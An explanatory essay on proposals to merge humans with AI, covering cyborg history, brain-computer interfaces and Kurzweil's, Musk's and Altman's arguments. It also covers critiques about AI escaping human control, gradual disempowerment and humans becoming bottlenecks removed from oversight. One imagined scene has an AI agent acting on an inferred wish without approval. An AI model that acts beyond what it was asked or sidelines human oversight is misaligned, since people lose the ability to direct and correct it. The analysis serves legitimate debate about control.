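# Merging humans with machines: augmentation, takeover and who would be in charge

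## What merging with machines means, and what it is to be in charge

Merging with machines is the proposal that people should join themselves to computers so closely, and for so long, that person and computer act as one system. Most proponents are responding to the prospect that engineers may one day build a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. People who stay as they are might then have little say in what happens to them. Proponents argue that humans would keep their place beside the superintelligence by merging with it. Critics reply that the machine would also be part of the merged system, and that joining a more powerful machine does not mean being able to direct it.

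A merger is a lasting union of a human and a machine so close that the two act as one, and the merged system is the human and machine together. A cyborg is a more modest combination, a living being with machine parts that work in feedback with its body. Cyborgs in this sense are already common. A heart pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity and responds to it, so anyone who has one is a cyborg, but nobody thinks that person has merged with an artificial mind.

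### Cyborgs, symbiosis and an older worry

The word "cyborg" comes from a proposal in space medicine. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, compared an astronaut in a sealed capsule to a fish that takes a little water along in order to live on land. They thought such a capsule could fail too easily and that it made more sense to alter the body, particularly the automatic controls that keep its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry steady. Their example was an osmotic pump, a capsule under the skin that releases a drug very slowly, as little as 0.01 ml a day for 200 days. Experimenters had already implanted such pumps in rats. Adding a sensor would make the pump part of a control loop. The sensor measures blood pressure, a circuit compares the reading with a reference value suited to space, and the difference sets the dose of a drug that raises or lowers the pressure. Other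 suggestions were much more radical, such as a fuel cell that would replace the lungs so that the astronaut need not breathe.

Clynes and Kline wanted to free the astronaut. Someone who must keep checking and adjusting equipment to stay alive becomes, in their phrase, "a slave to the machine". If this regulation ran automatically and unconsciously, the astronaut would have time to explore and think. The original cyborg was therefore a plan to keep a human in charge by taking away chores.

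The same article makes an awkward exception for psychosis. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so Clynes and Kline wanted a crewmate or a controller on Earth to be able to trigger the injection. The hardware hardly changes, but someone other than the astronaut now operates it. Little came of the plan at the time. Mullen recounts in *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up* that NASA commissioned a follow-up study, which concluded in 1963 that the technology of the day could not replace the heart, lungs or kidneys. The study also covered master control over an astronaut's brain and body.

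A few months before the cyborg article appeared, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close union. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, while the insect cannot eat without the tree. He wanted human brains and computers to work together about as closely, and he distinguished this from two existing arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies the direction and the machine only extends the arm or the eye. The reverse was a system that engineers had meant to automate completely but couldn't, so people stayed to do the jobs that the engineers had failed to automate.

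Licklider had some evidence that a partnership would be useful, though only from his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then understood the comparison in seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical labour they would need. A computer that took over the searching, calculating and plotting would therefore save time and widen the choice of what to work on. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between.

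Licklider did not expect this division of labour to last. People would set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the long run, which left symbiosis a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten, or five hundred. His concession was partly tactical, since he made it to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, but it is still striking in a founding document of human-computer partnership. In his account, the interim can end simply because machines become better at the human's share of the work, without their turning on anyone.

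The worry about who would serve whom is about a century older. In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then living in New Zealand. Butler noted that machines had developed much faster than animals and plants, and suggested that usefulness to humans shaped the development of machines as natural selection shaped that of living things. He wrote that engineers were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and that this power would in time be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He concluded that people were building their own successors, and that humans would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

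Butler's tone is satirical, and the future he sketches is fairly comfortable. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. But he thought the servitude had already begun, with more men every day "bound down as slaves to tend them". He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that humans were no longer free.

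Butler returned to the subject at greater length in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", a scholar in an imaginary country argues that machines serve people only on condition that people serve them, and he points to all those who spend their lives tending engines. His compatriots are persuaded and wreck their machinery. A rival writer in the novel argues that machines are extra limbs that humans keep outside their bodies, and that a man with a spade has merely lengthened his forearm. Butler explains in a preface that this part grew out of a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view. Later disputes about merging are still about whether the machine is better described as a limb or as a master.

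In the spring of 1960, between Licklider's paper and the cyborg article, the mathematician Norbert Wiener took Butler's fear seriously in the journal Science. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the idea that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. One of his reasons was that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence does not go with complete subservience. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. This is an analogy, and Wiener cites no actual master or slave to support it.

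Wiener's argument from speed is more solid. A machine may act faster than its owner can find out what it is doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

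### Degrees of joining

People can join with machines more or less closely. A loose form is the constant use of a tool outside the body, such as a smartphone that its owner consults all day for directions, names and advice. A person and an AI system working on the same task form a human-AI team, with or without an implant.

Brain-computer interfaces, or BCIs, connect people to machines more closely. They record signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. Recording brain activity is called reading, and stimulating the brain to change its activity is called writing. In the late 1990s the physician Philip Kennedy implanted an electrode in the brain of Johnny Ray, a veteran whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, and Ray learned to move a computer cursor with its signals. This was reading. An early example of writing came in 1978, when the researcher William Dobelle placed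 68 electrodes on the visual cortex of a man who had lost his sight as an adult. The electrodes stimulated the cortex based on a camera's picture, and the man saw shades of grey in a small field of view. Present-day implants are far more capable, but the same distinction applies to them.

The difference between reading and writing matters for control because a device that only reads must wait for the person's brain to do something, whereas a device that writes can start activity that the person did not. Surgeons put 100 electrodes into a nerve in the engineer Kevin Warwick's arm. He told Mullen that some of the incoming signals were quite strong because the team was trying to force his brain not to ignore them. But Warwick had volunteered, his brain made sense of the input, and the electrodes were in his arm rather than his head and were removed after a few months.

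Replacing brain tissue would be a closer merger still. The usual example is a chip that stands in for a damaged part of the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. The chip would take in the signals that used to reach the lost cells, compute what those cells would have sent on, and deliver that to healthy tissue. It would do part of the brain's own job, unlike an implant that works alongside the brain. In the most extreme case, someone might copy a whole mind into a computer. The result would have no biological part, so there would no longer be two parts, one of which could be in charge of the other.

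This scale measures how close a machine is to a person, which is a poor guide to how much the machine controls them. A phone in a pocket can control more of a person's day than a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve directly.

### Four tests of control

The dispute ranges from augmentation to subordination. Augmentation means adding machine abilities that serve the person's own ends and stay under the person's direction. A party is subordinate when its goals, choices and continued place depend on the other party. Licklider's mechanically extended man is a case of augmentation. The operators kept on only until engineers can automate the last few jobs are well on the way to subordination.

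Real cases are seldom so clear, and "in charge" can mean several things. It helps to split the phrase into four tests.

1. **Goals:** whose ends does the whole system serve?
2. **Choices:** who makes the particular decisions along the way?
3. **Overruling:** when the two disagree, whose decision stands?
4. **Disconnection:** who can cut off the other and carry on?

The controlling party is the part of the merged system that does best on these tests taken together. No single test is enough. Butler's horse is an example. A good owner feeds it and calls the vet, so the arrangement serves the horse's welfare in a way. But the owner decides what the work is for, picks the road, holds the reins and can sell the animal, so the horse is completely subordinate even when it is treated kindly. Butler admits in his letter that machines depend on humans to continue their kind until they can reproduce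 by themselves, so for now they would fail the test of disconnection.

A heart pacemaker gives a similarly mixed result. Its purpose is to keep the patient alive and active, and it has no goals of its own, so the goals are the patient's. But the device makes the choices. Many times a minute its circuit detects whether the heart has beaten unaided and, if the beat is late, sends a pulse. The patient is unaware of most of these decisions, could not usefully make them, and cannot overrule them by an act of will. A doctor can, by changing the settings from outside the body, so the power to overrule lies with a human outside the pair, much as it did with the controller on Earth in the cyborg article. A doctor can also disconnect the two by turning the pacing off, but a patient whose heart has almost no rhythm of its own could not carry on for long afterwards. The pacemaker could not meaningfully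 carry on either, since it has no function without a heart to pace.

By a simple count, this patient does badly. He or she does not make the choices, cannot personally overrule them and may not survive without the device. Yet almost everyone would call a pacemaker augmentation, probably because its choices are so narrow. It decides when the heart should beat and leaves every other decision to the person, which is the arrangement Clynes and Kline had in mind. So how much a machine decides must matter, as well as whether it decides.

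With a navigation app, by contrast, the driver names the destination and the app makes most of the choices about how to get there. Licklider observed that people give one another goals but had to give computers step-by-step courses, and that nobody would leave Boston for Los Angeles with every turn already specified. The app removes that difference, since the driver gives it a goal and receives a course. The driver has more say over the goal, though the company behind the app may have goals too, such as steering drivers past an advertiser.

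The driver can ignore any instruction from the app but rarely does, because a driver who cannot see the traffic three miles ahead has little reason to disagree. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the relevant knowledge. On most trips, the driver has only formal authority over the route, and the app has real authority.

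The driver can also switch the app off at any moment without risking their life, whereas many pacemaker patients can't safely switch off their device. A driver who learned the city before such apps existed will still arrive, a little late, but one who has followed spoken directions since their first driving lesson may not know the way home.

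## The view that joining with AI keeps humans in command

People who favour merging would say the driver depends on the navigation app because the two are separate. If the driver could consult the app's traffic data as easily as a memory, the driver would simply know the roads, and nobody would be giving instructions. Proponents want to connect people to AI this closely before it becomes much more capable than they are.

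The best-known arguments come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink; and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. All three recommend merging, but they have different worries and rely on different means of keeping humans in charge.

### Kurzweil: the machine part is still us

In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into stages that build on one another: physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. The next stage, the merger of technology with human intelligence, begins the Singularity, his name for a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

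1. Engineers will add machine intelligence to human brains in stages, and computerised neural implants are the first stage.
2. The machine part will at least double in power every year while the biological part stays much as it is, so the machine part will end up doing most of the thinking.
3. People are human because they keep extending their physical and mental reach, whatever they are made of.
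4. The merged system is therefore still human, and people who merge have not handed command to anyone else.

Kurzweil states the argument outright except for its conclusion, that humans stay in command, which he mostly leaves implied. He does promise, though, that people "will gain power over our fates".

The claim that the machine part will take over most of the thinking follows from arithmetic if its capacity keeps doubling every year. An implant that starts with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would match the brain after ten years. After twenty, it would have about a thousand times the brain's capacity, and the brain would contribute about a tenth of one per cent of the total. Kurzweil thinks biology cannot keep up because a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections and nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, while signals in machines can approach the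 speed of light.

Kurzweil agrees with many critics that the brain's share of the work will become tiny. He doesn't think this puts anyone else in charge, because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He argues that people will have designed them, partly on the model of the brain, and that civilisation is already a mixture of humans and machines. But this is a claim about civilisation as a whole, and someone could accept it and still wonder what becomes of a person whose brain now does a thousandth of the work.

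In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029. He expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test that year, meaning that a judge exchanging text messages could not tell it from a person. In the 2030s, he expects engineers to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The non-biological part of a mind would by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045, his date for the Singularity, merging would have expanded people's minds many millions of times. AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor.

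These dates are extrapolations, mainly from the falling price of computing. Kurzweil says the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate a thousandfold gain takes a little over thirteen years, so the forecasts for the 2030s and for 2045 are at least consistent with each other. The price of computing is a much poorer guide to how soon anyone can connect that computing power to a living brain.

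In September 2026 Kurzweil became product and vision advisor to Subsense, a Palo Alto start-up that is working on the connection and has raised $27 million, according to Oreskovic (2026) in Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read the activity of neurons or stimulate them. Kurzweil told the audience at the launch that phones are a barrier between people and the power of AI, and that the aim is eventually to merge the phone with the brain. IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes his hope that the method will take interfaces "beyond today's surgical constraints". That is a long way off, as Subsense is still experimenting on mice and had only a non-working model of the cap to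 show.

His view of what merging means has hardly changed in two decades. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he says that people made AI, which "did not come from Mars", and that expanding how they think is the definition of being human. In his view, people who merge with AI cannot lose command to the machine part because that part is them.

Kurzweil promises something different to people who decline to merge. The 2005 chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which Molly asks what will happen if she stays as she is. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, assures her that machines feel reverence for their biological heritage. "I'll be your revered pet," she replies. "Not what I had in mind." Kurzweil expects the new intelligences to look like devoted servants to unenhanced humans, though meeting those humans' wishes will take only a trivial part of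 the machines' ability. He compares keeping such people to preserving the rain forest, and Molly observes that the rain forest is not doing very well. On the four tests of control, Molly has her welfare looked after and little else. Kurzweil deserves credit for including her in the book, and on his account her position is a good reason to merge.

### Musk: a fast connection makes the AI part of you

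Musk's case for merging has more steps than Kurzweil's. Musk explained it to the writer Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* on Wait But Why. After years of warning people about AI, Musk had decided that the warnings were having no effect. He feared that a small group would monopolise the technology, or that an AI would escape human control.

1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody is going to stop its development.
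2. The more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
3. How separate it is depends mostly on the speed of communication, which is very low when people type.
4. A fast enough brain-computer interface would make the AI part of the person, so there would be no separate AI to turn on anyone.
5. If billions of people had such an AI, power would be spread too widely for a single ruler to take over.

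The steps about speed are meant to keep AI from escaping human control. Musk complained that people instruct their phones by moving two thumbs very slowly. With a partner that slow, he said, "the AI is just going to go by itself". He expected that with a fast connection, the AI would feel like part of the person's own mind. It would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system, a region involved in hunger and emotion. Urban adds that someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" without mentioning the limbic system.

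Urban was a sympathetic listener, but he had trouble holding on to the idea that the AI could be him. One evening he felt he understood it. The next day he tried to explain it to a friend, confused them both, and went back to imagining the AI as an outside system he would talk to.

Giving many people AI extensions is meant to guard against a human tyrant. Musk compared such a tyrant to Superman. He said there would be no difficulty if everyone came from Krypton, Superman's home planet, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. Musk wanted AI extensions to be available to everyone who chose to have one, which would produce "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". He had helped to found OpenAI for a similar reason, to stop any one developer getting far ahead of the others. He argued that an AI tied to the will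 of a great many people would produce outcomes that a great many people wanted.

He thought humans would otherwise be left behind as something like a house cat, and he described that as a good outcome.

In Musk's view, the human stays in charge because the AI acts on human will, through a connection fast enough to carry it. He told Urban that nobody could read a person's thoughts unless that person willed it, just as a mouth doesn't talk unless its owner wills it to. This reassurance covers reading thoughts, but Urban notes that a whole-brain interface could also stimulate any part of the brain, and that a clever hacker might use it to change how someone votes, or what they want, without their noticing. Urban expected a large brain-security industry to develop in response.

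Urban also objected that even with a very fast connection, a computer would still think far faster than a person. Musk granted this. "Does it solve all problems? No," he said, but raising the speed by orders of magnitude would help, and he could not see why anyone would go in another direction. His argument began with the survival of humanity, but this reply makes only the weaker claim that merging is better than staying separate. It leaves open whether merging is enough to keep people in command.

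Musk also did not want superintelligence to arrive long before the interface. In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well it worked for disabled people. By September 2026 Neuralink had implanted chips in roughly a dozen people, according to Oreskovic, and they let paralysed patients control computers. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of the first recipient, that Musk still thinks humans and machines will become one. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, Neuralink aims to start implanting chips in healthy people in 2030. AI has kept improving in the meantime, so by Musk's own reasoning the delay matters.

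*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto published in October, also makes the argument from speed. It describes a "bandwidth problem", in which AI grows more capable while people still direct it with keyboards and screens. Pugnet describes two approaches to alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people want. People can constrain the AI from outside ("alignment-by-control") or couple human values and intentions to it directly ("alignment-by-integration"). He thinks only integration will last. He expects control to work for a few years, after which AI will be too powerful to steer and humans who have not settled the terms of joining it will have no further say.

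Besides speed, this version relies on a different way of training AI. Pugnet wants developers to train it on brain recordings, so that it learns what people intend from the brain instead of guessing from what they write. On this view, humans would stay in charge because the machine's goals came from human brains. The term "phase lock" in his title is less reassuring. He defines it as the point at which two independent systems settle into one frequency, but one of his examples is an electronic circuit that follows the rhythm set by a master reference.

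Bashkansky (2026) is more optimistic in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. In July Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, which trains software to turn brain recordings, taken without surgery, into text. Bashkansky hopes AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you" rather than a brilliant colleague whom people struggle to keep up with.

The essay describes an imagined morning in 2027 when Bashkansky puts on a headband and looks over an AI agent's work. The software turns Bashkansky's confusion about a graph's labels and annoyance at a paragraph into written requests, which it sends to the agent every ten seconds without asking for approval. Then Bashkansky makes coffee, thinking of little except what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day. The agent detects this, decides it would be wise to update a graph before the lunch, and starts.

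Bashkansky, an enthusiast, presents this scene as effortless control, and the agent's work does serve Bashkansky's goals. But the agent updated the graph without being asked, after inferring a wish from a passing thought. By the test of who makes the choices, control has shifted toward the machine.

### Altman: one species instead of two rivals

Altman made his case in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. Compared with Musk, he was more interested in what happens when two powerful species share a planet than in the speed of the connection.

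1. AI will become capable enough to rival humanity.
2. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one of them can be.
3. Humans who remain separate can expect to fall behind.
4. If humans and AI became one, there would be no rival to fight, so a merge is the best case.

*Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes Altman's view that humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and is then no longer needed. According to Inc. Russia, Altman's post put the merge somewhere between 2025 and 2075.

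Altman also thought that the merge had already begun, partly because phones tell people what to do. If the early stages of merging look like this, he seems to have conceded the critics' point, because someone who takes instructions from a phone does badly on the test of choices. He could answer that people drifted into this arrangement without planning it, which is why he wanted the world to start taking the merge seriously. But his case would then depend on what counts as a "successful" merge, and the argument from rivalry contains no standard for that. Even if merging ended the conflict, it would remain unclear which side's aims the merged species would pursue.

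By 2025 Altman was no longer relying on merging to keep AI in human service. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) still writes that "the merge happens slowly", and he thinks fast brain-computer interfaces might arrive by around 2035. But he treats merging as optional, and expects some people to "plug in" and many others to go on living much as before. His proposal for keeping AI in human service doesn't mention merging. He wants developers first to solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

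He gives social media feeds as an example of what to avoid. Their algorithms, he writes, understand people's short-term preferences very well and keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. In 2017 he treated machines that steered their owners as evidence that the merge was under way. Eight years later he described much the same thing as a failure of alignment. The later view is easier to defend, but it implies that closeness to a machine does not by itself protect anyone, and that alignment has to come first. By his own account, alignment has not yet been achieved. In a 2026 interview quoted by Fortune, he says it makes him nervous to hear that people think they have solved alignment well enough to carry on, and asks whose values an AI should be aligned to if different parts of humanity disagree.

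Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, alongside three researchers and two technology entrepreneurs, one of whom, Alex Blania, is chief executive. The company announced a $252 million funding round in January 2026, with OpenAI as its largest investor, according to MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026). Merge Labs says its long-term goal is to connect biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's abilities and autonomy, and it hopes to do this without surgery. Inc. Russia describes a plan to communicate with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, using ultrasound that penetrates deep into the brain. This would suit Altman, who has said that he would not have anything implanted in his own head but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, as UNIAN reports.

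OpenAI says it invested because technology becomes more useful when people can express their intentions to it more directly. On this view, humans would stay in charge because the intentions would come from them. But the signals from such an interface are likely to be weak and noisy, so Merge Labs plans to have AI interpret them, which means software would decide what the user intended.

*Humanity's Next Leap* takes Altman's idea in a more political direction. It predicts that everyone will have AI assistants equivalent to a ten-person company, then a hundred-person company, then a thousand-person one. Each person would be like a chief executive, limited more by the quality of their goals than by their skills. The assistants might deal with one another in ways their owners could not follow in detail, and the paper says that augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up.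 It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work, but warns that humans "may well lose our primacy if we do not try". It also suggests that an AI with enough access to a person's brain data might describe their desires better than they could.

Hyperdimensional relies mostly on law to keep humans in charge. It argues that each person should decide whether and how to merge, with strong property rights over their computing tools and legal protection for data about what goes on in their mind. Its main concern is people who refuse. Those who merge would probably outcompete them, perhaps "comically so", and it concludes that governments would have to protect those who refuse, even though it is sceptical of regulation almost everywhere else. Hyperdimensional and Kurzweil's Molly therefore agree that people would be under pressure to merge, and if refusing means falling behind, the choice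 is less free than it looks.

### The premises that opponents deny

Some opponents accept Kurzweil's prediction that machines will do most of the thinking but deny that the result would still be the same person. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Others argue that a brain contributing a tenth of one per cent of the work would not remain part of the system for long.

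Critics of Musk's view argue that a fast connection does not give the slower partner command of the faster one, and that being joined to a more intelligent mind does not enable a less intelligent one to direct it. They also argue that an AI that feels like part of a person does not necessarily share that person's goals, since a device that can write to the brain might have created the feeling. And they doubt that billions of merged people would really hold power independently if a few companies owned and ran the machine half of every pair.

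Altman's critics can accept that a merged species would have no rival, but they deny that this settles who would be in command, because humans could be part of that species and still be subordinate within it.

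## The view that the human part becomes a bottleneck and drops out

Kurzweil welcomes a merged mind whose machine part does almost all of the thinking. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) starts from much the same forecast but concludes that the human part would not remain in such a mind for long. He briefly considers merging as a possible way to control advanced AI, and rejects it.

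1. Joining a person to AI helps at first, because AI built for narrow tasks adds abilities that the person lacks.
2. AI keeps getting more capable, while the human brain stays as it is.
3. The brain therefore becomes a bottleneck, the slow component that holds up the rest of the system.
4. Once the AI is superintelligent, the brain can't keep up and has nothing of value to offer.
5. The brain then loses its share of control completely, either explicitly or "at least implicitly".

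An OpenAI employee who writes online as roon made the same objection in June 2026, asking what a slow brain would be doing amid fast machinery.

Yampolskiy acknowledges in a footnote that genetic enhancement, or copying the brain into a computer, might stop the human part from falling behind. He doesn't consider either a solution, because he thinks either would replace humanity with what is essentially a different species.

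As an AI gets faster, the person checking its work becomes more of a bottleneck, even if they do nothing wrong. Suppose an AI takes an hour to draft a contract and a lawyer takes ten minutes to check it. Dropping the check would save a seventh of the time, which hardly seems worth the risk. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it drafts the contract in 36 seconds, but the lawyer still needs ten minutes. Dropping the check would now make the whole job almost eighteen times faster, so the firm gives up far more output by waiting for the lawyer.

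Removal is explicit if the firm dismisses the lawyer. It is removal in effect if the lawyer keeps the formal authority to reject a contract but signs them all unread because so many arrive each hour. The lawyer's decisions then no longer change what the firm does. Similarly, people who ask an AI to do and plan everything attract the rude label "meat proxies", as Landymore (2026) notes in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

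Being slower does not by itself put anyone in this position. For removal in effect to follow, four things would have to be true:

1. The work has to wait for the person often enough for the delay to matter.
2. What the person adds is worth less than the delay and the mistakes that come with it.
3. Someone gains by going ahead without the person, and no law, agreement or scruple prevents it.
4. The person's say over the goals, and over whether to stop, no longer changes what the machine does.

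Someone who lost only the routine decisions would still set the goal, like the driver with a navigation app. Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on the last condition, and the brain's slowness is only a weak reason to expect that condition to hold. A pacemaker's circuit works far faster than the heart, but that is no reason to remove the heart, because the circuit is there to serve it.

### When people stop adding anything

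Some kinds of work benefit enough from a person's contribution to justify waiting for it. As AI improves, a field may pass through three periods that differ in who does best and in how to spend a $1,000 project budget.

| Period | Who does best | Best use of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | Humans outperform AIs | All of it on human labour |
| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams outperform both humans alone and AIs alone | Some on each |
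| AI period | AIs outperform humans, and adding a human to the team makes little or no difference | All of it on AI |

"Cyborg" is a loose word here, since these teams need no implant. Licklider's interim was a cyborg period in this sense.

The budget test makes the idea of a bottleneck fairly precise. Carving a sculpture by hand is still in the human period. In the cyborg period, a project would spend some of its budget on both people and AI even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving a single dollar from AI to people would make the result worse, because the project would lose computing power or the human's advice would add errors. Someone could apply the test today by tracking how much trading firms spend on human analysts and on software.

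Fields need not move through the periods together. Some may never reach the AI period, and others may pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it. The order could matter a great deal. If AI became good at helping people reach agreements before it took over AI research, people would probably have a better chance of agreeing on limits.

To improve on an AI's decisions, a person has to overrule it sometimes, and has to know when. Someone who always accepts the AI's proposals makes its decisions no worse, but is in effect out of the system. Suppose the AI's judgement is better in 999 decisions out of 1,000. A person who could recognise the exception would be well worth keeping, at least if the exception mattered, but one who insisted on their own view at every disagreement would do much more harm than good. Results from chess and other human-AI teams are evidence of how well people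 can recognise such exceptions.

There are decent reasons to expect the cyborg period to last in some fields. Physical work may be harder to automate than work on a screen, and AI products have to fit local needs and laws. An employer has a reason to keep a person who adds even a little to what the AI could do alone, as long as that addition is worth more than the person costs. Customers may also want a human for the sake of having one. But optimists who expect this period to last "a long time" may mean only ten or twenty years. New kinds of work won't extend it unless people are useful at the new work too.

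Employment is also weak evidence of control. A musician whose audience insists on a human performer may have a job for life but no influence over what machines do in the rest of the economy.

### How competition could push people aside

In this passage, Yampolskiy doesn't explain who would remove the brain or why. The researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors gave one answer in early 2025, in a paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, even without an implant or a hostile machine. In their view, these institutions have served human interests fairly reliably only because they needed people to take part. If machines can do the same work more cheaply, the institutions lose that reason to serve people, and leaders who keep people involved lose out to those who don't.

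CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October 2026, illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer called Hammer Co. A technology company begins selling robots that make hammers and AI agents that run the business. The head of Hammer Co. has known the staff's families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys the robots. Most customers only want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. must buy them too or close. Nobody wants to disempower anyone, and every machine does what its owner bought it to do.

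The same pressure would apply to armies. If one side lets AI make decisions in battle, an enemy that waits for human commanders will be slower. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight, and that a state which no longer needs them is less likely to be democratic. He compared such states to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their people for revenue. Oil states give his argument some support, though they have always needed human soldiers and police.

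People who hand over work also lose the skill to check it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, points out that if something then goes wrong, no human may be able to fix it. A person who at first gave up only routine decisions could lose control this way. The managers of Hammer Co. might begin by reading the agents' plans carefully before approving them. After ten years without running a factory, they would no longer know which plans to refuse, even though they could still refuse them.

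David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the paper, doesn't think obedient AI would solve the problem. In August 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that politicians would gradually become "passthroughs" for AI advisers. At first this would probably make them better at representing voters. Politicians would also promise to keep humans in the loop, with a person approving important decisions, but he expects competition to make such promises too hard to keep. He thinks life might be very comfortable for a long time. The frightening stage would come later, when the machine economy had grown so large that people had to compete with machines for scarce land or energy.

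People with implants would face this pressure too. Two traders might each merge with an AI, where one AI waits for its trader's brain to approve every deal and the other trades without approval. If the first trader keeps losing money to the second, the first has a strong reason to stop requiring approval. Competition between merged people could therefore push each of them to give their own brain less to do, even if they merged to stay in charge.

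### Keeping a slow step on purpose

Competition won't necessarily push humans out if people are willing to pay for slower decisions. Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at steps fixed in advance so that they notice problems they would otherwise miss. A company that did this alone might lose business. But if the law made every hammer maker keep human managers, no maker could gain an advantage over the others by firing them, and customers would pay somewhat more for a hammer. Such a law would be harder to enforce against foreign manufacturers and impossible to enforce against an enemy army.

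People may also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include feedback that worsens people's position but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be unusual in history. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. It does less to show that opposition would succeed, particularly if people resisted only after losing the skills and economic leverage they would need.

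Similar choices arise inside a merged system. *Cognition spaces* (2026) covers tightly joined humans and machines, including people with future brain-computer interfaces. It separates systems in which the human can still monitor, interpret and restrain the whole from equally close-knit ones in which this control has weakened. The distinction is a definition and doesn't show which kind will be more common, but it does identify a form of human control that designers could try to preserve.

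### Whether the source of the goals has to be fast

The best reply to Yampolskiy may be that the human part could supply the goals, which does not require much speed. A navigation app can recalculate a route a thousand times without asking the driver for the destination again. The budget test is hard to apply here because a well-behaved AI would still need to learn what people want, even in an AI period. It is therefore not obvious that the best amount to spend on human input would be zero.

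Tom Davidson makes an economic version of this reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that an owner can stay competitive by telling AIs to make as much money as possible and never slowing them down with checks, and still own what they earn. On the four tests, this owner has given up the choices, but the system still serves the owner's goals. Davidson adds that if AI is aligned, handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better at getting them what they want. He compares keeping humans in charge of big decisions to leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old.

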